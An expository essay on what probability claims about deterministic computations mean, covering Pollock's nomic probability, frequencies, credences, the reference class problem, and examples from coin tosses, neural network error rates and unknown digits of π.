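# Nomic probability and what probability claims about deterministic computations mean

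## Kinds of probability, and why a fixed program is a puzzle

Probabilities are numbers between 0 and 1 that obey a short list of mathematical rules. Few people dispute the rules, but philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about what the numbers measure. Some take a probability to be how often something happens, and others take it to be how strongly somebody expects it. In *Probable Probabilities*, the philosopher John Pollock (2007) used a third notion, nomic probability, which is the proportion of physically possible things of one kind that also belong to a second kind. In card games these interpretations mostly give the same number, but the choice between them matters a good deal for computer programs, because people assign probabilities to programs that involve no randomness.

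### Deterministic computations

A deterministic computation is a procedure whose program and input together fix its output completely. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a deterministic algorithm in much the same way, as one that "given the same inputs, always produces the same outputs". A pocket calculator is a plain example. Many programs that look random fit the definition too. A card game on a phone shuffles the deck with a routine that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long and irregular sequence, and the same seed always leads to the same shuffle. Anyone who counts the seed as part of the input has a deterministic computation again. (Real machines stray from the ideal now and then, for instance when parallel processors add numbers in a different order and round differently. The puzzle below arises even for a machine that never strays.)

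A neural network is a deterministic computation that can be written as a function f(w, x). The input x might be a photograph, given as the brightness values of its pixels. The weights w are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. To compute f, the machine multiplies the input values by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. It repeats these steps on the results, layer after layer, until it produces an output such as the label "bicycle". Training is the search for good values of w. After training, the weights stay fixed and only x changes from one use to the next.

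Suppose an engineer says that a trained network with fixed weights w will mislabel a particular photograph x with probability 0.3. The output f(w, x) is either right or wrong, and it will be the same on every run. Once the engineer has run the network on x, the 0.3 is no longer useful. Even before then, w and x already determine the result, so it is unclear what "probability 0.3" could describe.

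The mathematical rules don't help here. In the standard system, which goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov's work of 1933, no probability is negative, whatever is certain has probability 1, and the probabilities of two things that cannot both happen add up. These rules require little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a function that assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one, which obeys them all. Hardly anyone would accept this as an account of probability, since probabilities must at least be able to take values in between. But with a fixed program and input, every statement about what the program does seems to be simply true or false. To get a probability of 0.3, we have to find something that varies or something that somebody doesn't know.

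### Definite and indefinite probability

Part of the trouble is that one English phrase covers two sorts of claim. Pollock illustrates the difference with a fictional make of car, the Xian. Among Xians with power door locks from one particular plant, 30% have a defective lock, compared with 1% of all other Xians. That plant makes 33% of Xians, and 85% of all Xians have power locks. If power locks are equally common at that plant and elsewhere, then 0.33 × 0.85, or about 28%, of Xians come from that plant and have power locks. The probability that a Xian has a defective lock is then 0.3 × 0.28 + 0.01 × 0.72, or about 0.09.

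That 0.09 is an indefinite probability, which is about a kind of thing. It is written prob(Bx/Ax), the probability that an A is a B, where x does not stand for any particular car. A definite probability is about one particular case or proposition and is written PROB(P). Suppose a mechanic finds that the lock on one Xian is broken. The definite probability that this car has a defective lock is now 1. This does not conflict with the indefinite probability for Xians in general, which is still 0.09.

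Owners care about their own cars, so before the mechanic arrives, an owner will probably apply the 0.09 for Xians in general to the Xian in the driveway. Philosophers call this step, from an indefinite probability to a definite one, direct inference. The usual rule, which Hans Reichenbach pioneered, is to find the narrowest class that contains the case and has a known rate. Insurers set premiums in roughly this way.

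The same distinction resolves part of the puzzle about programs. "The network mislabels night-time photographs with probability 0.3" is an indefinite claim, and it can be true even though w and x settle the output for every photograph. The definite claim, that the network mislabels this photograph with probability 0.3, is still puzzling. If it makes sense, something must determine the 0.3, and there are several candidates.

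### Frequencies and credences

The simplest candidate is relative frequency, the share of actual As that are Bs, which is attractive because anybody can count. John Venn, writing in 1876 about the proportions of male and female births, held that probability is nothing but that proportion. The standard difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, is that relative frequencies are too crude and too dependent on accident. A coin tossed once has a relative frequency of heads of 0 or 1, however well balanced it is. Two tosses allow only 0, 1/2 and 1, and a coin tossed an odd number of times could never count as fair. Some relative frequencies also don't seem to be probabilities at all. A man can put himself in a class with the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest, and find that half its members are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to say that his probability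 of being under seven feet is therefore 1/2. More tosses at least reduce the problem for the coin, but more runs don't help with a fixed network and a fixed photograph, since every run gives the same answer and the frequency of error is still 0 or 1 after a million runs.

Some frequentists have therefore turned from actual tosses to hypothetical ones, and define the probability of heads as the value that the share of heads would approach if the tossing went on for ever. A coin tossed only once can then have a 1/2 probability of heads. But this hypothetical frequency depends on an endless series that never takes place, with a coin that never wears out, and it is doubtful whether there is any fact about how such a series would go. No record of actual tosses, however long, limits the value that an infinite series would approach. That value also depends on the order of the series. The share of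 even numbers among the positive integers tends to 1/2 in their usual order, but to 1/4 if the same integers are rearranged so that an even number comes only in every fourth place. Richard von Mises, who built the most elaborate theory of this type, accepted that a single person's "probability of death" has no meaning in it. Hypothetical frequency also doesn't rescue the engineer's claim as it stands, because identical runs would all give the same result even in an endless series, so something would have to change from run to run.

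A credence is how strongly a reasoner believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Betting is the traditional way to measure it. Someone with credence 0.3 that the network is wrong about the photograph regards 30 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. Someone whose credences break the rules of probability can accept bets that guarantee a loss. For example, a person who pays 60 cents for a ticket on "wrong" and 60 cents for a ticket on "right" spends $1.20 to collect exactly one dollar. Credence applies easily to single cases, and it seems to suit the engineer. The standard difficulty is that people can bet consistently and still be confident of absurdities, so something further has to tie credences to the world. Programs also raise a more specific problem. The rules give every logical truth probability 1, and a program's output follows by logic and arithmetic from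 the program and its input. A reasoner who knew w and x and fully obeyed the rules would therefore already have credence 0 or 1 about f(w, x). Real people who know w and x can be unsure because they lack time to compute the output, and theories of reasoning with limited time allow for this.

### The reference class problem

Even when good frequencies are available, more than one usually applies to a single case. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. To add figures to this example, suppose Karl fails one in ten of his other exams, while four in ten of the other students fail statistics. His risk of failing would be 0.1 based on his own record and 0.4 based on the other students' results.

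Someone can reasonably use Karl's overall record if they have no information that sets statistics apart from his other subjects, or the other students' record if they have no information that sets Karl apart from them. The answers differ because they rest on different information, and Dawid observes that neither uses all of it. The full table of results would show both how able Karl is and how hard the statistics paper is. A good forecast should draw on both, but Dawid thinks it is far from obvious how. This is the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes with different rates, and the frequencies alone do not determine which rate is the probability for that case.

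Reichenbach's advice to take the narrowest class does not always help. The narrowest class that seems relevant might be Karl's own earlier attempts at statistics, and he may not have made any. The rates for the wider classes also need not determine the rate where they overlap. Pollock describes a patient, Bernard, who tests positive on two unrelated tests for a rare disease. Even if a doctor knows how common the disease is among people positive on the first test and among people positive on the second, the rules of probability put no constraint on how common it is among people positive on both.

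The same problem arises for photographs as for students. A picture of a bicycle at night belongs both with the bicycle pictures, of which the network might mislabel 2%, and with the night pictures, of which it might mislabel 30%. But we can narrow the class much further than we can for Karl, until it contains only this photograph. We can then find the error rate by running the network, and it will be either 0 or 1. So if we always prefer the narrower class, we never get a probability in between.

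### Four questions for any probability claim

Most of these difficulties come from stating a probability without saying what varies, how much weight each alternative gets, what stays fixed or known, or what would show the number to be wrong.

People do state probabilities without saying what varies, and listeners interpret them differently. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that three out of ten days like today are followed by rain. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this reading, but the most common answer in all four European cities was that it will rain for 30% of the time. The paper also describes a psychiatrist who warned patients on Prozac of a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant a percentage of patients, but many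 of them thought he meant a percentage of their own sexual encounters. With f(w, x), the inputs x may vary, the weights w may vary, or both may be fixed while only somebody's knowledge is incomplete. An average over inputs is a different quantity from an average over weights.

People who agree about what varies can still assign different probabilities, because they can weight the possibilities differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all lengths count equally, the probability that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2. The same cubes have faces of under a quarter of a square foot and volumes of under an eighth of a cubic foot, so the probability is 1/4 if all areas count equally and 1/8 if all volumes do. The weighting matters at least as much for photographs. If every possible grid of pixels has the same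 weight, nearly all of the "photographs" are meaningless speckle, so an error rate over them is a poor guide to the error rate on pictures that people actually take.

When people apply a group's rate to one person, they can easily lose sight of what stays fixed. When Angelina Jolie explained her preventive mastectomy in 2013, she wrote that her doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. According to Dawid, the figure apparently came from a testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Only the mutation stays fixed there, and everything else about the carriers varies. More knowledge can also make a correct rate the wrong one to use. If a teacher learns that Karl is unusually bright, the failure rate among all students is still accurate, but it is no longer a sensible estimate of his chance of failing.

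A single outcome almost never shows that a probability claim was wrong. After the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, Barack Obama said that it had been "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there. He was there, but that does not show that 55 was too low. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every few days is easier to check, because anyone can collect those days and see whether it rained on about three in ten of them. An error rate over photographs can be tested in the same way, using new photographs from the same source. The engineer's 0.3 for one photograph cannot be tested this way, because running the network replaces it with a 0 or a 1 and does not show whether 0.3 was reasonable before the run.

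## A coin tossed once and destroyed: probability as a proportion of physically possible cases

Suppose somebody tosses a well-balanced coin once, sees it land tails and melts it down. The coin's relative frequency of heads is 0 and will stay 0, but most people would say that the coin was fair and had a 1/2 probability of landing heads. Pollock (2009) uses a case like this in *Probabilities for AI* to argue against the theory that probabilities are relative frequencies. He concludes that a claim about tosses of a fair coin has to cover possible tosses as well as actual ones.

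Several earlier writers had developed similar ideas. In 1922 the statistician R. A. Fisher identified probabilities with ratios in a "hypothetical infinite population" from which the actual data are a random sample. Henry Kyburg later gave theories of this sort their first precise form and the name "hypothetical frequency theories", though he did not endorse them. The version in the previous section relied on an endless series of tosses of one coin. Pollock instead considers the set of all the tosses that could take place, each of which may be the only toss its coin ever gets.

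Pollock models this kind of probability on laws of nature. The law "All electrons are negatively charged" applies to every electron that could exist under the laws of physics, not just those that do. A statistical law can have the same scope but state a proportion. Pollock's example is a law that gives hadrons, the family of particles that includes protons and neutrons, a probability of 0.5 of being negatively charged. On his reading, this means that half of all physically possible hadrons would be negatively charged. Because such probabilities are based on laws, they are called "nomic", from the Greek word for law.

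### Which things to count

Pollock, in *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* (1990), takes a possible world to be a complete way that things could have been. A world is physically possible if nothing in it breaks the actual laws of physics. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, empirical and conditional inductive possibility*, points out that even a completely empty world is physically possible according to most physical theories. An empty world contains no coins, so it doesn't affect any proportion of coins.

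Let G be the property of being a balanced coin that somebody tosses exactly once, and let F be the property of landing heads. Whether a coin is G or F can vary between possible worlds. The same coin can be G in one world and never tossed in another, and it can land heads in one world and tails in another. We therefore can't just collect all the possible coins that are G and count how many are F.

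Pollock therefore counts pairs. A physically possible G is an ordered pair (w, x), where w is a physically possible world and x has the property G in w. (In the previous section w stood for the weights of a neural network. In this one it stands for a world.)

A small example has three worlds and two coins, a and b. In world 1 somebody tosses only a, which lands heads. In world 2 somebody tosses both coins, and a lands tails while b lands heads. In world 3 somebody tosses only b, which lands tails. The possible Gs are (1, a), (2, a), (2, b) and (3, b). Two of these four, (1, a) and (2, b), are also Fs, so the proportion is 1/2. Coin a counts twice, once as heads and once as tails, and the pair (3, a) does not count because nobody tosses a in world 3.

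The nomic probability prob(Fx/Gx) is this proportion taken over every physically possible world. A law without exceptions is a limiting case. If the laws guarantee that every G is an F, the set of possible Gs lies inside the set of possible Fs, and the probability is 1. Pollock also treats two properties as identical if exactly the same pairs have them, so redescribing the coins can change a probability only if it changes which pairs qualify.

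### Proportions without counting

Pollock writes ρ(F, G) for the proportion of the set G that also belongs to the set F. For finite sets this is just a ratio of counts:

ρ(F, G) = #(F∩G) / #G

Here # means the number of members of a set, and F∩G is the set of things in both F and G. The miniature example gives 2/4.

The real sets are infinite, because infinitely many possible worlds contain coins, so counting cannot give a proportion. For example, matching 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on gives every whole number its own even partner, with no even number left over. By the standard test for comparing infinite sets, there are therefore as many even numbers as whole numbers. The same is true of the multiples of a thousand. In each case, the ratio of counts would be infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value.

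Counting in order and watching where the share settles doesn't help either, because the share depends on how the list is arranged, as the previous section showed with even numbers. Possible coin tosses, unlike whole numbers, have no usual order, so there is no reason to prefer one arrangement to another.

Pollock's response is to keep the algebra of counting and give up the counting. He assumes that ρ obeys, for infinite sets, the rules that ratios obey for finite ones. These are the usual axioms of conditional probability:

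- ρ(X, Y) is never less than 0 or more than 1.
- If every member of Y is in X, then ρ(X, Y) = 1.
- If Z has members, and none of them is in both X and Y, then ρ(X∪Y, Z) = ρ(X, Z) + ρ(Y, Z), where X∪Y is the set of things in at least one of the two.
- If Z has members, then ρ(X∩Y, Z) = ρ(X, Z) × ρ(Y, X∩Z).

The last rule is familiar from everyday arithmetic. If half of all possible tosses land heads, and one in ten of those lands on the floor, then one in twenty possible tosses lands heads on the floor.

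Pollock adds a few more rules that hold for finite sets. The most useful is for combinations: ρ(A×B, C×D) = ρ(A, C) × ρ(B, D), where A×B is the set of all pairs with the first member from A and the second from B. He often heard the objection that this rule secretly assumes statistical independence, and he replies that it is only arithmetic. Suppose two of four hats and three of five coats are red. Then six of the 20 possible hat-and-coat outfits are entirely red, and 6/20 = 1/2 × 3/5. Independence would be a claim about which hats people wear with which coats, but the arithmetic holds whatever they wear.

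Pollock uses this rule to prove a law of large numbers for proportions. If the proportion of As in an infinite set B is p, almost all sufficiently large finite subsets of B contain a proportion of As close to p. For example, if the proportion of heads among possible tosses is 0.5, more than 99% of sets of 1,000 possible tosses contain between 459 and 541 heads. If the proportion is 0.6, fewer than one set in a billion contains 503 heads or fewer. The law thus connects the proportion among possible tosses with the counts people can observe.

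The rules still do not single out one function, since a function that gives heads 0.5 and one that gives heads 0.6 can both satisfy them all. Pollock thinks it unlikely that anyone could pick out the right function without appealing to prob itself. So he postulates that there is some proportion function ρ for which prob(Fx/Gx) = ρ(F, G), rather than defining ρ.

### Is the account circular?

A critic can fairly object that this explains very little. It says that "probability 1/2" means that half of all possible tosses of the coin land heads. But counting gives no proportion for infinite sets, and the proportion Pollock has in mind is identified only as the one that matches the probability. If this were a definition, it would be circular.

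Pollock says the postulate gives only the formal properties of prob, meaning the rules that prob obeys. He does not offer it as a definition. People get the numbers by induction, observing the share of heads in a sample of tosses and inferring that the probability is approximately the same. Pollock also showed in 1990 that, under his assumptions, prob and ρ can each be defined from the other, so evidence about one is evidence about the other. For the melted coin, the evidence comes from tosses of other coins that were physically like it.

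The 1990 book makes the strategy explicit by explaining nomic probability through its role in reasoning: how people estimate it from samples, how they calculate some values from others, when a high value justifies a belief, and how the values apply to single cases. Pollock uses possible worlds to help state the rules for calculating, but he insists that nobody has to believe these worlds exist. One might similarly explain the bishop in chess by giving its moves, with no further account of what a bishop is. Other theories of laws also start from something unanalysed. Meacham (2022), in *The Nomic Likelihood Account of Laws*, posits one fundamental relation, "nomic likelihood", and characterises both laws and chances in terms of it.

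This reply answers the charge of circular definition, but it makes the theory depend heavily on induction. Suppose people toss 1,000 balanced coins and see 503 heads. That supports 0.5 over 0.6, because such a sample would be ordinary if the proportion were 0.5 and extremely rare if it were 0.6. But "rare" here means rare among possible samples, which is what ρ itself measures. Someone could insist on 0.6, and hold that the actual world happens to contain one of the very rare samples, without contradicting any of Pollock's axioms, although this would be unreasonable. Pollock tries to derive the rules of induction from a simpler principle, the statistical syllogism, which lets a reasoner infer a belief about a single case from a high probability, provided that the properties are suitable for induction (he calls them "projectible"). Anyone who already trusts induction, as scientists do, can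 accept this. But the phrase "half of all physically possible tosses" gives no way to find the number other than the sampling that people did anyway.

### How a deterministic world can contain a probability of 1/2

If the laws of nature are deterministic, the way a coin leaves the hand and its surroundings together determine how it will land. The nomic probability of heads can still lie between 0 and 1, because worlds with the same laws can have different starting conditions.

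Suppose a simplified coin always starts heads up, spins end over end and stays in the air for half a second before somebody catches it. At 20 turns per second it makes ten full turns and lands heads. At 21 it makes ten and a half and lands tails, and at 22 it lands heads again. Heads and tails therefore alternate in bands, each one turn per second wide. If the possible tosses range from 15 to 25 turns per second, the heads bands cover exactly half of that range.

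Half of the range of spins is half of the tosses only if all spins have equal weight, and the deterministic laws do not require this. For this coin, weighting each spin in proportion to its speed still gives exactly 1/2, and weighting it in proportion to the square of its speed gives 0.4997. Any weighting that changes smoothly and not too steeply gives nearly the same result, because neighbouring bands get nearly the same weight. This stability is a large part of why people agree about coins. Getting a very different result would require giving the heads bands extra weight, and no law about the motion of a single coin forbids that.

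The philosopher Jenann Ismael argues in *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) that any theory, deterministic or not, needs a probability measure over the physically possible trajectories. These are the courses of events that the laws allow. Ismael (2011) gives the reasons in *A Modest Proposal About Chance*. Nobody ever knows the complete state of a real system or can isolate it perfectly from its surroundings. What people know is compatible with indefinitely many exact states, and so with indefinitely many futures. Newton's laws separate the possible futures from the impossible ones, but without a measure they don't distinguish the futures worth worrying about from the negligible ones. The theory would then make almost no testable predictions.

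Asking for a "flat" measure is not enough either. As with the factory's cubes in the previous section, a measure that is flat over one quantity, such as the speed of a toss, is not flat over another, such as its height. Ismael's solution is to postulate the measure together with the laws and judge the two jointly by how well they predict what people observe.

This is close to Pollock's procedure, and Ismael names his 1990 book as an early precursor. Both begin with probabilities about kinds of things and derive single cases from them. Ismael writes PrG(A/B) for the general probability that a random pick from the Bs will be an A, and then defines the chance of an event e at a time t as

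Ch_t(e) = PrG(e / history before t)

Once the coin has landed tails, the chance of heads is 0, because the outcome is in the past. This fits how people use the word "chance", since nobody thinks yesterday's toss still has a chance of coming out differently.

But in a deterministic world, the complete history also settles tomorrow's toss. The chance of heads is then already 0 or 1, and the 1/2 belongs only to the general probability for balanced coins. An exception arises because Ismael, to fit relativity, replaces the complete history with the events from which light could have reached the relevant point. Something outside that region might still interfere, so a chance can lie between 0 and 1 even under deterministic laws. Since people never know the complete history, Ismael recommends averaging the chances over all the histories that might be the actual one, giving more weight to the more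 credible ones. Pollock instead builds the limits of people's knowledge into his single-case probabilities, so on his account the probability of heads on a particular toss can be 1/2 even in a deterministic world.

### From tosses in general to one toss

There is an intermediate step between all balanced coins and a single toss, which is to consider one coin and all the tosses it might have had. Let Gxy mean that x is a toss of the coin y while y is balanced, and let Fxy mean that x is a toss of y that lands heads. For a particular coin a, Pollock's principle Individuals is

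prob(Fxy / Gxy & y = a) = prob(Fxa / Gxa)

The principle equates two probabilities. On the left, the reference class is all tosses of all balanced coins, which the condition y = a then restricts to tosses of a. On the right, the coin is a from the start. The melted coin can therefore have a probability of its own, because x still ranges over every toss that a could have had. The words "while y is balanced" are necessary because in some physically possible worlds somebody has bent a. Pollock endorsed Individuals in 1990 and later cited it as a reasonable principle that cannot be written in the standard probability calculus, which has no variables for things.

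The same step works for a program. If x ranges over photographs and y over neural networks, fixing y as one particular network leaves the proportion of photographs on which that network makes an error. If the photograph is also fixed, only the rest of the world can vary. A faultless machine running that network on that photograph gives the same output in every physically possible case, so the nomic probability of an error is 0 or 1.

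A proportion among physically possible individuals is still an indefinite probability, about tosses of such a coin in general. To get a probability for the one toss that took place, we need direct inference, which uses the narrowest class that the toss is known to belong to and for which the probability is known. In Pollock's notation, PROB(Fa) = prob(Fx/Gx), where a is the toss and G is the property that defines this class.

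The rule uses a class only if the spectator knows both that the toss belongs to it and what the probability of heads is in it, so the answer need not be 0 or 1. There is always a narrower class than "tosses of a balanced coin", such as the tosses that start in exactly the same way as this one, where deterministic laws make the probability of heads 0 or 1. But an ordinary spectator knows neither how the toss started nor which of the two values goes with that start, so the rule skips this class and gives 1/2. For a spectator whose film shows that the simplified coin left the hand at between 20.6 and 21.4 turns per second, the rule gives 0. The engineer of the previous section who has not yet run the network is like the ordinary spectator. If the narrowest class with a known error rate is night-time photographs, and that rate is 0.3, then the definite probability of an error on this photograph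 is 0.3.

The rule gives no answer when two classes apply and neither is narrower than the other. Pollock gives figures for Bernard, the patient with two positive tests. People with Bernard's symptoms have the disease with probability 0.6. A positive result on the first test raises this to 0.7, and a positive result on the second raises it from 0.6 to 0.75. Direct inference supports both 0.7 and 0.75 for Bernard, so under the standard theories no probability is justified for him. Yet most people would expect a figure above 0.75, since each test is evidence for the disease. If the tests err independently, both among the sick and among the healthy, the probability is 14/17, or about 0.82. Pollock argues that it is reasonable to estimate the joint probability from the three known ones, as long as nothing else we know counts against the estimate.

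### Empty classes and limited knowledge

Some reference classes have no members in any physically possible world. Signals that travel faster than light are one example, if relativity is correct. A set with no members lies inside every other set, so the second axiom gives a probability of 1 both that a faster-than-light signal is strong and that it is not strong. These values don't contradict each other, because the addition rule applies only to classes that have members, but they are useless.

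Pollock's 1990 book also describes the probability that P would be true if Q were true, which is closer to what people usually mean when they suppose something false. It is the proportion of worlds where P is true among the nearest worlds where Q is true. The nearest worlds are roughly those that differ from the actual world no more than Q requires. If the nearest worlds with faster-than-light signals can have slightly different laws, a proportion among them could be informative. This doesn't help when Q is false in every possible world, such as when Q is a false statement of arithmetic, because there are then no worlds to compare.

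In the book, Pollock also defines definite probabilities in terms of nomic ones and derives the rules of direct inference from other parts of his theory rather than assuming them. In *The theory of nomic probability*, Pollock (1992) calls these definite probabilities "mixed physical/epistemic probabilities" and regards them as the kind that decision theory needs. They are physical because they rest on proportions that do not depend on anybody's opinion, and epistemic because the reasoner's knowledge determines which proportion to use. Two people with different knowledge can therefore have different definite probabilities for the same toss without either being mistaken.

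A single example can show how all these numbers differ. Suppose a mint strikes 1,001 balanced coins of the simplified kind. Testers toss 1,000 of them once each and get 503 heads. Then they toss the last coin, which lands tails, and melt it. Before it lands, three people consider the probability of heads. Ana knows the test results. Ben knows them too and has seen the film of the launch. Carl knows what Ana knows, but he has a strong feeling about heads.

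| Quantity | Coin in the air | After it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Relative frequency of heads for the last coin | none yet | 0 |
| Relative frequency of heads for the batch | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| Nomic probability of heads for balanced coins | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Definite probability for Ana | about 0.5 | 0 |
| Definite probability for Ben | 0 | 0 |
| Carl's credence in heads | 0.7 | 0 |

Ana and Ben agree about every nomic probability, including that about half of all possible tosses of such coins land heads and that none of the tosses at 20.6 to 21.4 turns per second do. They differ about this toss only because Ben can place it in the narrower class.

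Carl's credence of 0.7 in heads is a fact about him, and it is consistent with the rules of probability as long as his credence in tails is 0.3. But if he regularly assigns 0.7 to heads, then before each toss Ana can sell him a 60-cent ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and she will make about ten cents a ticket on average. Many people who think of probability as credence would add a rule that Carl should match his credence to the objective probabilities he knows about. Under that rule he would move to about 0.5, and he would need something like Pollock's proportions to find that value.

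If the mint had instead struck only one coin, and nobody had ever tossed a coin before, there would be no earlier frequency for the batch, but Carl could still have had his 0.7. On Pollock's account, the nomic probability of heads would still be about 1/2, although nobody would have had a sample of tosses from which to learn it.

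## A digit of π that nobody has computed: uncertainty about a necessary truth

A tossed coin could have landed the other way. No digit of π could have been different, yet people still give probabilities for the digits they don't know. In November 2025 the technology site StorageReview finished computing the first 314 trillion decimal digits of π, after its server had run for about 110 days. No larger set was available in August 2026, when Razeto and Rossi (2026), in *Can π generate itself?*, tested how random those digits look. (The headline of Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) gives the record as 340 trillion, but the article below it has 314.)

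The quadrillionth (10¹⁵th) decimal digit is about three times as far out. Alexander Yee, who wrote the program StorageReview used, estimated in Numberworld's *News (2024)* that a single machine would run out of storage somewhere between 500 trillion and 1 quadrillion digits. Volunteers with almost two thousand computers have found the quadrillionth binary digit using a shortcut that skips the earlier ones, but it does not produce decimal digits.

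Let E be the claim that the quadrillionth decimal digit of π is even. Most people would give E a probability of 0.5, since five of the ten digits are even. But a deterministic program can compute a digit of π from its position alone, so E is a claim about what a known program outputs for a known input.

### One digit, several reference classes

Pollock's nomic probabilities are proportions of pairs of worlds and things, and here the things are decimal positions. Only one position fits the full description, "is the quadrillionth position", so there is one pair for each world, and the digit is the same in all of them. (Space may be so curved in some of those worlds that a large circle's circumference is noticeably more or less than π times its diameter, but that doesn't change π, which mathematicians can define without circles, for example as 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …).) So either every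 pair has an even digit or none does, and the nomic probability that the digit is even is 1 or 0.

Under the wider description, "is a decimal position of π", the positions vary, but the digits are still the same in every world. The probability of an even digit is therefore the proportion of even digits in the whole expansion. Mathematicians expect this to be one half because they expect π to be normal. In base ten, a number is normal if each digit makes up a tenth of its expansion in the long run, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on for blocks of every length. Émile Borel proved in 1909 that almost all real numbers are normal, but as Razeto and Rossi note, nobody has proved that π is.

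The evidence about how π's digits are distributed comes from counting. Razeto and Rossi cut the known digits into blocks and read each block as a point in a square. If the points are spread evenly, about π/4 of them should lie inside a quarter circle drawn in the square. They used about 22.4 trillion points, and the share inside gave an estimate for π of 3.14159313, with a standard error of 0.00000035. The true value is 1.4 standard errors away, and truly random points would miss by at least that much 17% of the time. They also counted how often each of the ten million seven-digit strings occurred, separately in each of 628 files, and found no sign of bias. If all strings are about equally common, about half of the digits are even.

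As with the coins, no finite count can establish the proportion, because some numbers agree with π for the first 314 trillion digits and contain only 1s and 3s after that.

We can prove the figure of one half for a different class, all real numbers between 3 and 4, with the digit's position held fixed. If we weight these numbers by length, so that each tenth of the interval counts equally, exactly half of them have an even quadrillionth digit. But π is one particular number with a short definition, and nobody drew it at random from the interval. The proof therefore bears on π only for someone who sees no relevant difference between π and the other numbers.

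Pollock's rule of direct inference, which uses the narrowest class with a known probability, works for the digit much as it did for the coin. Pollock illustrates the rule with cars and patients, so applying it to π is an extension. The narrowest class contains only the quadrillionth position. Its probability is 0 or 1, but nobody knows which, so the rule cannot use it. A reasonable estimate for the wider class of all positions is one half, so PROB(E) = 0.5.

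This depends on how strictly one reads the rule. A person who knows that the probability in the narrow class is 0 or 1 also knows that it is not 1/2. If that knowledge ruled out the wider class, the rule would give no number for E. It would also give none for an ordinary coin in a deterministic world, since the spectator knows that tosses starting exactly like this one all land the same way. So anyone who wants to keep the 1/2 for the coin has a reason to accept it for the digit.

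### Is one half only a report of ignorance?

This 0.5 may seem to mean only "I don't know", since it would no longer apply once somebody computed the digit. The digit is also the same in every possible world, whereas the coin lands heads in some physically possible worlds and not in others.

Still, ignorance alone would not produce the right probabilities. Consider the claim that the quadrillionth digit is a 7. Someone who knows only that a claim is either true or false, and splits the probability equally, gives 0.5 to both this claim and E. Someone who uses the class of all positions gives 0.1 to the 7 and 0.5 to E. Both are equally ignorant of the digit, but the second will do much better in a long series of bets on sevens.

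Pollock has a principle for people who know as little as the first person. A set of 10 million objects has subsets of every size from 0 to 10 million, but 99% of them have a size within about 0.08% of 5 million, because there are far more ways to choose about half the objects than to choose a much smaller or larger share. Pollock extends this result to infinite sets and concludes that, for any properties F and G, it is reasonable to assume prob(F/G) = 0.5 until there is a reason not to. If exactly one of n alternatives must be true, the assumption becomes 1/n for each. So a person who knows only that there are ten digits can assign a probability of 0.1 to the 7 and 0.5 to E, and a person who has studied the 314 trillion known digits can assign the same probabilities with far better support.

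So the 0.5 depends partly on π and partly on what the reasoner knows. The proportion of even digits in π doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge, but the reasoner uses that proportion, instead of 0 or 1, because they haven't computed the digit at this position. Pollock called his single-case probabilities mixed physical and epistemic probabilities. The probability of E is also mixed, but its non-epistemic part comes from mathematics instead of the laws of physics.

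### The digit and the printout

Everything so far concerns a mathematical function, which assigns a digit to each position. A run of a program is a physical event that can go wrong, and so is a calculation by hand. William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, published 607 decimals of π in 1853. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan later noticed how few of them were 7s. According to *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora 2026), there were 44, where about 61 would be expected. A random sequence would have so few 7s only about one time in 85, though at least one of the ten digits would be that rare about one time in nine. De Morgan asked whether the shortage was a property of π or ordinary fluctuation. But only Shanks's first 527 decimals were correct, so the last 80 that De Morgan counted were the results of a mistake in the calculation.

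Computers also make errors. Yee reports that one soft error, a passing hardware fault that corrupts data, and several hard drive failures have occurred during π records set with his program, all in the early records. TechRadar reported that engineers found an arithmetic error in one of the program's multiplication routines during a run to 105 trillion digits. Hardware faults and software errors affect the probabilities differently. A passing fault happens in some physically possible runs but not others, so the nomic probability that a run prints the wrong digit can be, say, 1 in 1,000. A programming error that always has the same effect gives the same wrong digit in every run on a faultless machine. The machine is then correctly computing some other function, and the nomic probability of a wrong digit is again 0 or 1.

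For this reason, running the same program again is a poor check. Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher* normally requires two computations by methods so different that an error in either would almost certainly make the digits disagree. Two computations of the square root of π fail this test if they compute π differently but then use the same square root routine. Checking π itself is quicker because the main program is designed to carry any error through to the last digits, which the shortcut for binary digits then checks directly. For the earlier record of 300 trillion digits, the computation took 225 days and the check about six hours.

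Suppose a machine is about to compute the quadrillionth digit of π, that it errs in 1 run in 1,000, and that each of the nine wrong digits is then equally likely. If the true digit is even, the nomic probability that the machine prints an even digit is 0.999 + 0.001 × 4/9, or about 0.9994. If the true digit is odd, it is about 0.0006. A person with credence 0.5 in E, the claim that the digit is even, averages these and gets a credence of 0.5 that the machine will print an even digit. The two claims still differ, because the machine could print a 4 in some worlds and a 7 in others, while the digit of π would be the same in all of them.

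### Why the axioms leave no room for doubt

Pollock's theory creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep the 0.5. He treats two properties as identical if exactly the same pairs have them. If the digit is even, then "is the quadrillionth position" and "is the quadrillionth position and has an even digit" are the same property. Everybody knows that the quadrillionth position has the first property. If they therefore know that it has the second, then E has probability 1 for everybody, including people who have never heard of π. To avoid this, we have to say that what a person knows depends on how a property is described, not just on the property itself.

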